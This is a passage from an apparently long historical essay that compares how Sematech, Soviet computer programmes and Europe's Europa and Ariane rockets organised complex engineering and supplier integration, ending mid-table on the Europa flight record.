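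The members had good reason to worry about their suppliers. Many American equipment companies were small, short of cash and dependent on a single product. In early 1989, members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American firms. They told Mayer that several Japanese suppliers had delayed delivering advanced equipment to American companies by two years or more. They also disliked sharing chip designs and marketing plans with suppliers that might have corporate ties to their strongest Japanese rivals.

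The change divided the consortium. Its largest members already had advanced processes and mainly wanted to preserve domestic suppliers, but the smaller ones had joined to get those processes. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing ways to make better chips, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996).

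### The auditors' assessment

By GAO's count, Sematech spent $990 million from 1988 to 1992, with the 1992 figure taken from its budget. About $371 million went on outside research and $349 million on building and running its own facilities. The rest covered salaries, purchased services and other expenses. Lithography was the largest research effort, at $145 million. By the summer of 1992, Sematech seemed on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make chips with 0.35-micrometre features using only American equipment. Sematech and several of its members thought this would bring American equipment level with Japanese equipment but not ahead of it.

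The review also compared chipmakers' probe yields, using figures from the consultancy VLSI Research. Probe yield is the percentage of chips that pass the last electrical test before the wafer is cut up.

| Year | American yield (%) | Japanese yield (%) | Japan's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
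| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

VLSI Research credited Sematech with cutting Japan's lead in yields from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991, but the timing makes this hard to accept in full. The lead had already fallen from 19 points in 1987 to 11 by 1989. Sematech had only three supplier contracts in place by the middle of 1989, and machines improved under those contracts could hardly have reached many factories that year. Workshops and shared data may have helped sooner. But American yields would probably have risen anyway, since companies losing money to better-run competitors have a strong reason to improve.

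GAO also said it was "not clear" how much Sematech had helped American chipmakers and equipment makers stop losing market share. AT&T, a Sematech member, warned that American chipmakers usually held their share in recessions and lost it when the market recovered. Irwin and Klenow point to other causes, including a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and the growing importance of microprocessors relative to memory chips. GAO's review relied mainly on written answers from Sematech, its members and the Defense Department, all of which had some interest in the programme looking successful.

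### How GCA lost its customers

GCA had built its business on an early bet that chipmakers would adopt the stepper. The trade association SEMI gives much of the credit to GCA's Bill Tobey, who won over both customers and GCA's management despite the early stepper's high price and low speed. For a few years GCA had little competition, which may have made it easy to ignore customers' complaints.

A former GCA executive quoted by Pieczulewski recalled that by 1980 Japanese users found the company's first production stepper unreliable, slow and difficult to operate, with a lot of downtime. Japanese chipmakers had previously accepted machines that passed American companies' tests, but now they set their own performance standards. GCA knew this but did not respond, because it believed a machine good enough for Americans should satisfy everyone. It also spent too much effort treating reliability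 problems and too little solving them.

Another account in the same thesis describes Nikon's first prototype as "a very lousy machine". Japanese chipmakers put it in a factory beside a GCA stepper and compared the two over three or four years, helping Nikon improve its machine. Nikon was therefore learning from customers GCA had disappointed. By 1984 Nikon had 60% of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30%.

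The industry then went into a slump. GCA lost about $100 million in 1985 and 1986 and cut its workforce by roughly 70%, to about 1,000 people, according to the online history *FAB / VOL. II*. A company in that condition has trouble keeping the field engineers who maintain its machines, and losing them would have worsened GCA's reputation for unreliability. In 1988 General Signal, an industrial conglomerate with a small stepper business of its own, rescued GCA for $70 million to $80 million, including its debts, according to Tech Monitor.

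When Sematech became involved, GCA's relations with its American customers were, in Mayer's words, "virtually severed". Sematech bought 14 of GCA's improved AutoStep 200 steppers and installed them at IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The four companies used them in ordinary production and reported on their performance and GCA's support. GCA used this feedback to design its next stepper, the XLS. For a while, Sematech was close to a committed buyer for GCA, and because it paid for the machines, the four companies risked little. After the trial, IBM bought its four steppers for their book value of $2.3 million, while AMD leased two and returned two.

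The XLS was a good machine. GAO concluded that GCA and SVG had introduced steppers that "close this technology gap" with Japan. Digital Equipment chose the XLS for a new factory. At least two other members bought a deep-ultraviolet version, but they wanted it to develop future processes, which takes far fewer machines than mass production. Two other early users, the National Security Agency and a Navy electronics centre, were also unlikely to need many.

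Later in 1992 General Signal decided to sell GCA and concentrate on its core businesses. The division had lost about $7 million in the first nine months of the year, according to Tech Monitor, and General Signal expected the sale to cost it $58.2 million after tax. General Signal found no buyer and closed GCA's stepper business in May 1993. *FAB / VOL. II* estimates that Sematech had spent about $70 million on GCA, roughly what General Signal had paid for the company. Robert Noyce, the Intel co-founder who ran Sematech in its early years, had testified in 1989 that the consortium would be judged by its success in saving America's optical stepper makers.

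GCA's lens-making subsidiary, Tropel, outlasted its parent, and the glass company Corning bought it in 2001 for $190 million, more than twice what General Signal had paid for all of GCA. Tropel could sell its skills to other customers after the stepper business ended, but the people who knew how to make the parts of a GCA stepper work together no longer had one to work on.

### Silicon Valley Group and the Micrascan

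The second supplier nearly disappeared before Sematech could do much for it. Perkin-Elmer, which had dominated the market before steppers, wanted to leave lithography. IBM helped keep the business from closing, and SVG bought it in 1990.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers had been working on a step-and-scan machine, an early version of the scanner architecture that later became standard. SVG developed this design further as the Micrascan, and in June 1992 it unveiled the Micrascan II, for chips with features of 0.35 micrometres. SVG struggled to find customers, however, and in 1993 it talked to Canon about sharing the technology. Canon could have brought money and experience in volume production, but the American government objected to the transfer to a Japanese company, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Although the government could block the transfer, it had no way to supply the orders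 SVG lacked.

SVG survived for another eight years. ASML's *ASM Lithography Holding NV to acquire Silicon Valley Group Inc* (2000) valued the company at about $1.6 billion in ASML shares. The Pentagon was uneasy about SVG's optics subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, because some of its technology went into spy satellites. ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001) announced that the government had approved the merger in May 2001, after ASML agreed to explore alternatives for Tinsley. The purchase left the United States without a major lithography company of its own.

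Issues in Science and Technology suggests that American policy still partly succeeded, because technology funded by the United States strengthened a European alternative to Nikon and Canon. This is partly right, since the programme began out of fear of dependence on Japan. But ASML became the market leader in 2002, only a year after buying SVG, which left very little time for SVG's designs to change ASML's products. The same article also says that ASML won customers in Europe, South Korea and Taiwan that could not get early access to the best Japanese machines. Winning these customers seems the more important cause of ASML's rise, and GCA and SVG failed to win customers at home.

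### Why the members kept buying from Japan

Sematech's members helped to pay for the American steppers and in return got a right of first refusal, with no duty to buy. Several leading members wanted to keep using Nikon and Canon machines, and even wanted the Japanese companies to have the new American technology. They doubted, reasonably given GCA's record, that GCA and SVG could build enough machines, deliver them on time and support them afterwards.

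American chipmakers with a good place in Nikon's queue also risked losing it if they moved their orders to GCA. Suppliers can make only a few of their newest machines at first, and they give large, loyal customers early deliveries. Early delivery matters because a chipmaker earns its best profits just after an advance in lithography, before its competitors have the same equipment.

Each member could therefore want an American stepper maker to exist, as insurance against Japanese suppliers, but prefer that somebody else buy its machines. If every member reasoned this way, there would be no American maker left. Fear that the supplier would go bankrupt probably discouraged purchases further, because a factory needs spare parts and service for years. Each customer who stayed away for this reason made bankruptcy more likely.

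Sematech's grants were too small to replace the missing customers. Its lithography spending averaged $29 million a year, shared mainly between two companies. Pieczulewski puts world sales of lithography and associated equipment at about $1.2 billion in 1989, so Sematech's annual spending equalled about 2.4% of the market. That was enough to help a company develop a new stepper, but not to pay as well for a worldwide service organisation, stocks of parts and the next model, which companies normally fund from sales.

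A demonstration can succeed on a deadline with the best engineers watching over a few machines, but a maker has to satisfy customers repeatedly. Chipmakers choose most of their steppers when they build or re-equip factories, and Mayer had warned that improved machines must be ready in time for these purchases. A supplier that misses one round faces several years of weak sales before the next, even if its machine is now as good as anyone's, and General Signal was unwilling to wait that long.

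Sematech's early contracts had made this harder by giving members the exclusive right, for a year, to buy equipment developed with its money. The rule was meant to reward the companies that paid for the research, but it kept small suppliers out of most of the world market when they most needed sales. Sematech relaxed it in 1991. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including Japanese chipmakers, as soon as a product was ready, although members could still order first.

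The government could have required members to buy American steppers in return for its money, as some in the Defense Department would have liked. This would have given GCA and SVG more time and much more feedback from factories. It could also have damaged the chipmakers, which were trying to catch up with rivals that used the best Japanese machines. Sematech's members had founded it to save their own businesses, and they were not going to accept worse production lines for their suppliers' sake.

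### The case for Sematech

Outside lithography, Sematech has a better record. It gave competitors a lawful place to discuss common problems, something they had avoided doing for fear of antitrust law. Moore said they found they were all moving in roughly the same direction, so each could avoid some duplicated work and some dead ends. Sematech also took a leading part in pursuing the Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmaps, which set out what chipmakers would need from their equipment and when. A small supplier benefits when its customers agree about the next machine, even if it receives no grant.

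Sematech helped SVG narrow the design of its machine for coating wafers with resist. Several chipmakers had asked SVG for their own modifications, and it was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A Sematech team ranked the subsystems and made the top ten the standard system, which cut development time by nine months. No single customer could have told the others to wait, so the consortium exercised a kind of authority over the design by settling what the buyers wanted, but it left SVG to build the machine.

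Sematech also created a standard procedure for qualifying equipment, or checking that a new machine performs as promised. Engineers used planned experiments to find the machine's best settings, then ran it for long periods to see what failed. A standard model of the cost of ownership combined purchase price, running costs and the cost of spoiled wafers, so buyers could see when a cheap but unreliable machine would cost more overall. At least eight of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had adopted it. In VLSI Research's 1990 survey of equipment customers, downtime fell to sixth among complaints, after ranking first for 15 years.

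Other American suppliers benefited too. Sematech worked with Applied Materials and Lam Research on machines that etch patterns into wafers. Using its cost model, it estimated that improvements to a tungsten-deposition machine from Genus, a smaller company, saved more than $2 million a year per machine in full use. Motorola equipped a new factory with nearly 80% American machines, although it had expected to buy most of them abroad. Intel planned to move $150 million of purchases to American suppliers. Members were willing to buy American when they trusted the machine and its maker, so national loyalty, or the lack of it, is a poor explanation for what happened to GCA.

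The economists Irwin and Klenow tried to measure what Sematech's members gained by comparing research spending, as a percentage of sales, at 71 American semiconductor companies, including six of Sematech's 14 original members, from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and events that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without Sematech.

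They consider this good news, because members could share results and stop paying for the same research several times over. In their model, a member's effective research is

R = I + 2θS

where I is its own research spending and S is the members' combined contributions to Sematech, which the government doubles. The factor θ is the value to one member of a dollar spent at Sematech, compared with a dollar of its own research. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of sales, S is 14% of one member's sales. Each can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and lose nothing. After paying its dues, it saves (28θ − 1)%.

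Putting the estimated saving of 1.4% into this formula gives θ ≈ 0.086. Each dollar spent at Sematech would then have been worth about 9 cents to any one member, or $1.20 to all 14 together. The overall return looks modest, but it was a good deal for the members, who supplied only half of each dollar. The calculation assumes that Sematech's research could directly replace the members' own, so it is a rough guide at best.

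Irwin and Klenow argue that savings of this kind do not justify a subsidy, since companies already have a private incentive to share costs. They think the case would be stronger if Sematech had led its members to spend more on research that also helped outsiders. Flamm and Wang object that companies which jointly commit to such research may still spend less in total, so one cannot infer from lower spending why they cooperated. Flamm told the National Research Council's symposium that he had re-estimated the effect with a modified model and found about zero difference between members and other companies. He added that neither a rise nor a fall in spending would show whether the public money was well spent.

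Federal funding ended in 1996, and the members kept paying for Sematech at higher levels than before. Flamm and Wang reasonably take this as a sign that the companies found it worthwhile. But those companies were chipmakers, which could gain a great deal from Sematech while buying all their steppers from Nikon.

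## Soviet computers and chipmaking equipment

Sematech could help improve American steppers, but it could not make chipmakers buy them. Soviet planners, by contrast, decided which machines most users would get. They also assigned work to institutes and factories, and they faced little foreign competition at home, partly because Western governments restricted exports. Yet guaranteed orders and steady money did not reliably create integrators in Soviet computing.

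From 1970, Soviet and Bulgarian factories built nearly 17,000 mainframes in a family based on IBM's machines. Soviet engineers also designed their own supercomputer, the Elbrus. Both programmes ran years late, and many of the machines broke down often. But the Soviet state also built missiles and spacecraft that worked, so central planning alone cannot explain the delays and breakdowns.

### The decision to follow IBM

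In the late 1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaux were developing computers and related equipment, and programs written for one model seldom ran on another. IBM's new System/360, a range of large and small machines, avoided this problem because every model ran the same software. In 1966 the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which controlled most of the computer industry, ordered a similar range called Ryad ("row"), later known as the Unified System or ES. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became the programme's chief designer in 1977, recalls in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that the ministry gave the project to a third design group because two leading ones were busy with their own machines.

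A government commission recommended IBM's architecture in January 1967, mainly so that Soviet users could run IBM's software. In 1969 a deputy chief designer proposed switching to a similar design that Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens were making under an American licence. Both companies, unlike IBM, were willing to help. The programme's leaders refused because much of the paperwork already assumed IBM's design and IBM had better software. The official history dates the decision to December 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision to the journal at least five years before that. The government probably reached the decision in stages.

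By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project. The plan called for seven computers and sixty types of peripheral, such as disks, tape drives and printers. The head of the intergovernmental commission said the project drew on 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants. Bulgaria, hoping for large exports to the Soviet Union, began building 14 factories for disks, tapes and other equipment.

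A Council of Chief Designers, chaired by a Soviet official, nominally had authority over design. It imposed IBM's architecture and common standards on most of the family. But Hungary wanted to build a French design and Czechoslovakia wanted to use instructions from ICL and Siemens machines, and the council let them. The programme was meant to produce compatible computers, but these two were incompatible with the rest. Poland was supposed to become a major producer of the ES-1030, but it had built only one prototype by 1975, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). It preferred its own Odra computers, which it made under a British licence.

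The CIA compared the original goals with what the first machines achieved. Speeds are in thousands of operations per second, and memory is in thousands of characters.

| Model | Developed in | Planned speed | Actual speed | Planned memory | Typical memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
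| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Minsk finished developing the ES-1020 in 1971 and Yerevan the ES-1030 in 1972. East Germany finished the ES-1040 in 1973, and Moscow finished the larger ES-1050 the same year. Serial production began in late 1972, two years behind plan. A Soviet planning official had hinted that users would have 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975, but the CIA estimated that the whole bloc had made about 1,700, of which 1,370 were Soviet. That estimate was probably too high, since Przhijalkovskiy counts only 1,025 from the Soviet Union and Bulgaria combined. Output then rose to slightly over 1,000 a year and stayed there until 1990.

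### Disks, software and servicing

*Soviet RYAD Computers* describes the processors of the medium-sized machines as satisfactory by 1977, but users still complained of overheating and of frequent breakdowns of the peripherals. The worst peripherals were the magnetic disk drives, which are themselves precision machines. Most ES computers used Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes, or Western ones that held 30. Dust got into the poorly made drives, their metal parts expanded when the temperature changed, and scheduled maintenance alone put them out of use for long periods. Bulgaria bought many of its recording heads from the West, legally and illegally. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that Bulgarian and Soviet engineers had quickly adopted some mechanical features of Western drives, such as the motors that move the heads. But the best drives were still about ten years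 behind American ones, compared with seven or eight years for mainframes.

A shortfall in one component could weaken the whole machine. The main memory consisted of tiny magnetic rings, designed to be 0.6 millimetres across. Factories apparently had trouble making them and used 0.8-millimetre rings, which needed more power and gave off more heat. The CIA thought this partly explained why typical machines had only a quarter of the planned memory. Many IBM programs needed more memory and disk space than an ES computer had, although IBM's software had been the main reason for copying IBM.

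Moving the software was also harder than the planners expected. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that IBM's microprograms, the lowest level of instructions, were almost useless on Soviet circuits because these ran at different speeds, so Soviet programmers had to write new ones. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary.

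Soviet computers were poorly serviced even before the ES. The CIA estimated that the Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet data-processing computer, ran for 20 hours between failures, compared with several hundred for American machines. According to another CIA memorandum, manufacturers did not train customers in programming, and computers sometimes stood idle for months because nobody could program them. In 1977 Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western users thought a computer had to run for at least 16 to cover its cost. Soviet computers also needed two and a half to three times as many staff as Western ones. Factories met their plans by delivering computers, so they had little reason to care how well the machines ran afterwards.

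Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, call the Unified System "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. This is fair for the architecture, but the engineering varied a great deal between countries. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and an American manufacturer that examined one found it highly reliable. East Germany had taken an IBM machine apart and put at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work into its own version. The circuit board matched no known Western board, and part of the processor's logic seems to have been original, so the machine was not simply a part-by-part copy.

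The Moscow institute's ES-1050 nominally had the same architecture as the East German machine, but its designers chose very fast circuits that ran extremely hot. They mounted them on 12-layer boards, where American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of components. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after delivery. The comparison is imperfect because East Germany had better access to Western parts and machinery. Still, the same council and the same copied architecture produced one good machine and one bad one, so the result depended heavily on the organisation that built it.

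### Elbrus

The Elbrus came from the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, whose engineers had built the country's fastest computers since the 1950s. Most of its customers were military and wanted it for missile defence, space missions and weapons design, which require high speed and few interruptions. The most thorough account is Wolcott's dissertation, *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), which is based partly on interviews with Soviet engineers.

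Work on the Elbrus computers began around 1970 under Vsevolod Burtsev. The designers borrowed ideas from the American Burroughs 6700, but they had little information about its hardware and designed their own from scratch. Up to ten processors shared the same memory and could take over one another's work. The Elbrus-1, which passed its state tests in 1979, was a stopgap with slower chips until the designers could build the machine they wanted, the Elbrus-2. Prototypes of the Elbrus-2 ran in 1984, a ten-processor machine followed in 1986, and full production lasted from 1987 to 1992. By then the factories had made more than 200 processors.

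A full Elbrus-2 could perform about 125 million operations per second on a standard mix of instructions. In Wolcott's comparison of single processors on 24 scientific test programs, the Elbrus-2 averaged 2.7 million calculations per second and the American Cray X-MP averaged 15.26 million, about 5.7 times as many. Most of the difference came from the Cray's clock, which ran 4.9 times as fast (one cycle every 9.5 nanoseconds, against 47 for the Elbrus-2). The Elbrus design therefore made good use of slow components on mixed work. It did much worse on long runs of identical calculations, for which the Cray had special hardware and a theoretical peak speed 22 times as high. Burtsev's team had underestimated how important such work would be.

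At the state tests in 1985, an Elbrus-2 processor ran for 92 hours on average before it failed, and a technician needed 0.6 hours to repair it. In a machine with ten processors, one would fail about every nine hours. The machine was designed to switch out the faulty processor, restart its work on another and carry on while technicians made the repair. At the nuclear weapons centre Arzamas-16, a skilled crew kept the centre's Elbrus running nearly all the time. Even so, long calculations could fail halfway through, and one user called running them "nerve-wracking".

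Customers without such a crew did badly. The Estonian Academy of Sciences expected an Elbrus-1 by the end of 1980. Parts arrived by the end of 1981, but the machine did not run until 1986, after the Estonians bought a cooling station from Finland. A later director of the institute admitted that it had shipped this Elbrus "practically untested". The machine had only about 70 megabytes of disk and drum storage, and people seldom used it.

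Much of the delay came from the chips. The institute designed the Elbrus-2 around modules of eight to ten chips each. The modules were so unreliable that engineers at first replaced about five a day. Switching a processor on and off tended to break chips, which by one estimate added a year or more to debugging. The designers then turned to gate arrays, which are chips with ready-made circuits that a computer maker connects to suit its own design. Their ceramic frames cracked because the cooling system could not remove heat fast enough. Improved gate arrays finally replaced the modules in 1989. The average time between processor failures reportedly rose to between 240 and 500 hours, although the architecture had not changed.

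The improvement suggests that weak components held back the Elbrus more than its design did. Wolcott considers it largely academic whether the architecture was too complex or the chips too poor, because the problem was the mismatch between them. But avoiding such mismatches is part of an integrator's job, and people had warned early on that the machine was too complex for the available chips. The institute knew this too, but its mission was to build the fastest machine possible, and it used its demands to push suppliers forward, so many of the parts were themselves prototypes.

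The institute had the knowledge to integrate the machine but little power over its suppliers. The high-performance projects it led received more than 100 million roubles a year, up to three quarters of which paid for supporting work elsewhere. Hundreds of enterprises took part, and most parts came from a single factory. Chips came from the Ministry of the Electronics Industry, which was separate from the ministry responsible for computers, and a representative of an Elbrus factory recalled a yearly battle for them that often reached the ministers. The institute set up its own groups to design chips and circuit boards, and built a machine to test chips for the electronics ministry. This improved its relations with that ministry's designers but did not make the factories deliver good chips on time.

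### Zelenograd, Minsk and Jena

The electronics ministry had its main research centre at Zelenograd, a purpose-built town near Moscow, and the Planar works in Minsk made the ministry's lithography equipment. The electronics minister, Alexander Shokin, believed in exact copying. Chris Miller's *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack (2025), describes him ordering engineers to copy an American chip "one-for-one" within three months.

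A chip's circuit diagram is much easier to copy than the process that makes it. According to the CIA's 1980 study, early Soviet diagrams for one important family of chips were identical to those of Texas Instruments. The factories had trouble making the chips, and later versions contained an extra transistor. American manufacturers kept such circuits fast by adding gold to exact spots on the chip, which probably required more precise processing than Soviet factories could manage. The CIA judged that Soviet processing was five to seven years behind.

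Output suffered as well. Until 1973 the factories made only small quantities of the chips that the smaller ES computers needed. Few of the chips worked, and the armed forces took the best. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output also made the factories slower to learn which steps in the process spoiled the most chips. American manufacturers attributed their high yields largely to volume, which helped them find those steps quickly.

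Even a complete foreign factory might not solve the problem, because it still depended on Soviet suppliers. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made computer memories out of magnetically coated wire, with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the plant produced fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA's 1985 report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment, which was built to work with Japanese materials.

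The ES programme also tried to improve its supply of chips. In 1983 the Moscow institute that led it agreed to design the final wiring layers of gate arrays on blanks from Mikron, a plant in Zelenograd, and set up a department for the work. In May 1985 the radio minister, who feared a reorganisation, removed the department from the institute. The two sides then quarrelled so much that the first computer with these chips, the ES-1087, appeared only in 1988. A factory in Penza refused to produce the computer, saying it lacked the money and equipment. Przhijalkovskiy, who gives this account, ran the institute and may not be neutral. But Western and Japanese manufacturers were already using gate arrays in their large computers by 1984, and the lack of suitable chips had stopped half of the third ES generation.

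East Germany tried putting the chipmaker and the equipment maker under one management. On 11 February 1986 its Politburo decided to develop a one-megabit memory chip, according to the German weekly Jungle World. Outdated electronics were making the country's machinery harder to sell abroad, according to the DDR Museum's *gdr 1 megabit memory chip*. That year the government moved the Dresden microelectronics centre into the Carl Zeiss Jena group, according to CPU Shack's *East German CPU's*. Zeiss and the East German company Elektromat Dresden developed lithography machines, coating systems and etchers for the project. The engineers who built the equipment could therefore learn directly from the people who used it.

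On 12 September 1988 Zeiss presented a chip to Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader. Some staff had swapped the original for a similar one shortly beforehand, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. American and Japanese companies had prototypes by 1984, so East Germany was about four years behind, a respectable result for a small country under an embargo. But a laboratory's best sample doesn't show that a factory can make most of its chips work. Pre-series production began only in 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist the following year, before it could show that the chip was worth making.

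Planar outlived the Soviet Union and still works with Zelenograd. In December 2024, it and the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center finished testing what Moscow's mayor called Russia's first lithography machine for 350-nanometre features, according to TrendForce (2025). www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026) reports that the centre now sells the machine and plans to start producing a 130-nanometre model in 2027. The partners have kept the ability to build a complete machine, but they are more than thirty years behind, since SVG unveiled its Micrascan II for 350-nanometre features in 1992.

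### How the missile builders managed it

The Soviet Union was far more successful with rockets. After the Second World War, Sergei Korolev led a council of six chief designers, each responsible for one part of the system. Valentin Glushko designed the engines and Nikolai Pilyugin the guidance. They worked for different ministries, but Korolev was responsible for the whole rocket and could settle conflicts between its parts. Government decrees bound the ministries to his schedule, and military inspectors in the factories could reject bad parts. In August 1957 the council's R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance, and about six weeks later another R-7 launched Sputnik.

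The system depended on the chief designers accepting Korolev's authority. In the early 1960s he and Glushko disagreed over the fuel for the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, and Glushko would not build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had much less experience with rockets. The first stage needed 30 of Kuznetsov's engines, and the programme never fired them all together on the ground, so any problems in how they affected one another were likely to appear first in flight. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972. A late start, a shortage of money and Korolev's death in 1966 also hurt the programme.

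The ES programme copied some of these arrangements. It had a Council of Chief Designers, and the Ministry of Defence had the final right to inspect its designs. Przhijalkovskiy concedes that inspection improved reliability, but thinks it did more harm than good by making the computers heavier, slower to develop and more expensive. The armed forces bought no more than 20% of them, so most buyers paid for military requirements but had none of the military's power over factories. Unlike Korolev's colleagues, who had all worked on the same rocket, the council's members represented governments with industries of their own to protect.

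It was also easier for missile builders to design around bad components. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers that did the same job. Individual computers failed during test flights, but as of 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the whole computer system did. Tripling the hardware makes sense on a missile, which flies once for less than an hour, but it would be expensive for thousands of office computers that have to run for years, especially when customers had to maintain them with little help.

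The Elbrus was an intermediate case. It had a powerful military customer, a respected design institute and an original architecture, but still took about fifteen years to go from the first design work to full production. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated defence work across the ministries, could have forced the chip factories to cooperate. But the commission kept changing which computer it backed, and work on the Elbrus slowed whenever something else had priority.

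### Why civilian computing did worse

The decision to copy IBM, which people often blame, does little to explain why disks failed or why factories ignored their customers. The Elbrus was an original design and had many of the same problems, while East Germany copied IBM more closely than anyone and built the best of the early ES machines. Copying did tie the ES to designs that were already several years old, and its first two generations each appeared seven or eight years after IBM's.

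Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee, COCOM, but the controls left gaps. The Soviet Union secretly obtained IBM computers in the 1960s, and by 1982 American officials thought that Soviet-bloc intelligence had acquired enough technology to threaten national security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reports. Published manuals and other IBM documents proved more useful than the stolen hardware, according to the CIA's 1980 study. IBM's architecture was therefore hard to keep secret, but Soviet engineers could not ask IBM for advice when a machine failed or order a steady supply of Western parts.

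East Germany's success with the ES-1040 is probably the best evidence that the export controls mattered, because its engineers had more Western components, machinery and know-how than their Soviet colleagues. The Yerevan factory is evidence against this, since the Soviet Union bought it openly and still could not run it properly. The controls probably widened a gap that would have been large without them. They seem to have done the most harm in disk drives and chipmaking machines, which depend on manufacturing skill that manuals do not contain.

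Poor components explain much of the trouble with Soviet computers, as the gate arrays in the Elbrus-2 showed. Making chips was also an integration problem, since many machines and materials in a factory have to work together, but it fell to the electronics ministry rather than the computer ministry. This division made the problem harder to solve. Computer designers could specify and even design the chips they needed, but the factories were under another minister, had targets for quantity, and preferred familiar products that were easy to make. Only people at the very top of the government could give orders to both sides, and they had little time for technical problems such as cracked chip frames.

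Pressure from users might have made up for some of this, as it did for Nikon's first stepper. GCA lost customers by ignoring their complaints, but a Soviet factory that did the same usually kept its customers, because they were assigned to it and could not buy elsewhere. This gave ES factories the secure demand that GCA and SVG lacked, but removed a good reason to improve.

Users showed their preferences in the 1990s, once they could buy foreign equipment. Przhijalkovskiy estimates that about 1,500 of them replaced their ES machines with cheap second-hand IBM mainframes. Another 2,000 kept their ES computers and software but replaced the worn disk drives with ones made for personal computers.

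## Europe's rockets from Europa to Ariane

Six Western European governments and Australia agreed in 1962 to build a satellite launcher, but they gave nobody the authority that Korolev had over Soviet rockets. Their rocket, Europa, flew eleven times from 1964 to 1971 and never put a satellite into orbit. Largely the same countries and companies then built Ariane under French leadership. Its first version also flew eleven times, from 1979 to 1986, and nine of those flights succeeded.

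Few pairs of projects come as close as Europa and Ariane to a controlled experiment in how to organise complex engineering. The comparison is imperfect because the funding, the technology and the engineers' experience changed along with the organisation.

### A rocket divided by country

Europa began with Blue Streak, a missile that Britain had cancelled as a weapon. Harold Macmillan's government offered it to Europe as the first stage of a launcher, hoping to save the investment and help Britain's application to join the Common Market. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, call the resulting organisation "a child of political, not technical parentage".

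That organisation was the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Britain built the first stage, France the second, called Coralie, and West Germany the third, called Astris. Italy made the test satellite and the fairing, the nose cover that protects a satellite on the way up. Belgium built a guidance station, and the Netherlands built the telemetry, the radio equipment that sends back data on a rocket's performance. Australia provided the launch range at Woomera. Britain paid about 39% of the budget, France 24%, West Germany 22% and Italy 10%, and Belgium and the Netherlands covered the rest.

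Each government managed its own part of the work through its own contractors. ELDO's central staff, the Secretariat, could do little more than coordinate them. According to *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of how American and European space programmes were managed, the member states also limited access to the data the Secretariat needed to fit the parts together. They hoped to learn their neighbours' technology while protecting their own.

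The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, a pioneer of the CERN laboratory, had pointed out in 1961 that CERN's members designed its machines together and awarded contracts on merit, whereas this rocket would come in pieces from four countries. If the pieces did not fit, he wrote, "one can easily foresee the disputes that will arise". He was right about the difficulty, though he also had an interest in protecting Italy's own space programme.

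### Eleven flights

The first five flights tested only the British stage, on its own or with dummy stages on top. The dates and causes in this table come from Krige and Russo.

| Flight | Date | Live stages | What happened | Where the fault lay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | June 1964 | First | Fuel sloshed in the emptying tanks and the rocket tumbled, seconds before its planned shutdown | First stage |
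| F2, F3 | October 1964, March 1965 | First | Success | |
| F4 | May 1966 | First | Ground staff ended the flight after two minutes, probably unnecessarily | Probably not in the rocket |
| F5 | November 1966 | First | Success | |
| F6/1, F6/2 | August and December 1967 | First and second | Second stage malfunctioned both times | Second stage, largely its electrical equipment |
| F7 | November 1968 | All | Third stage stopped five seconds after ignition | Third stage, apparently a helium leak with strong vibration |
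| F8 | July 1969 | All | Third stage failed | Third stage, an electrical fault |
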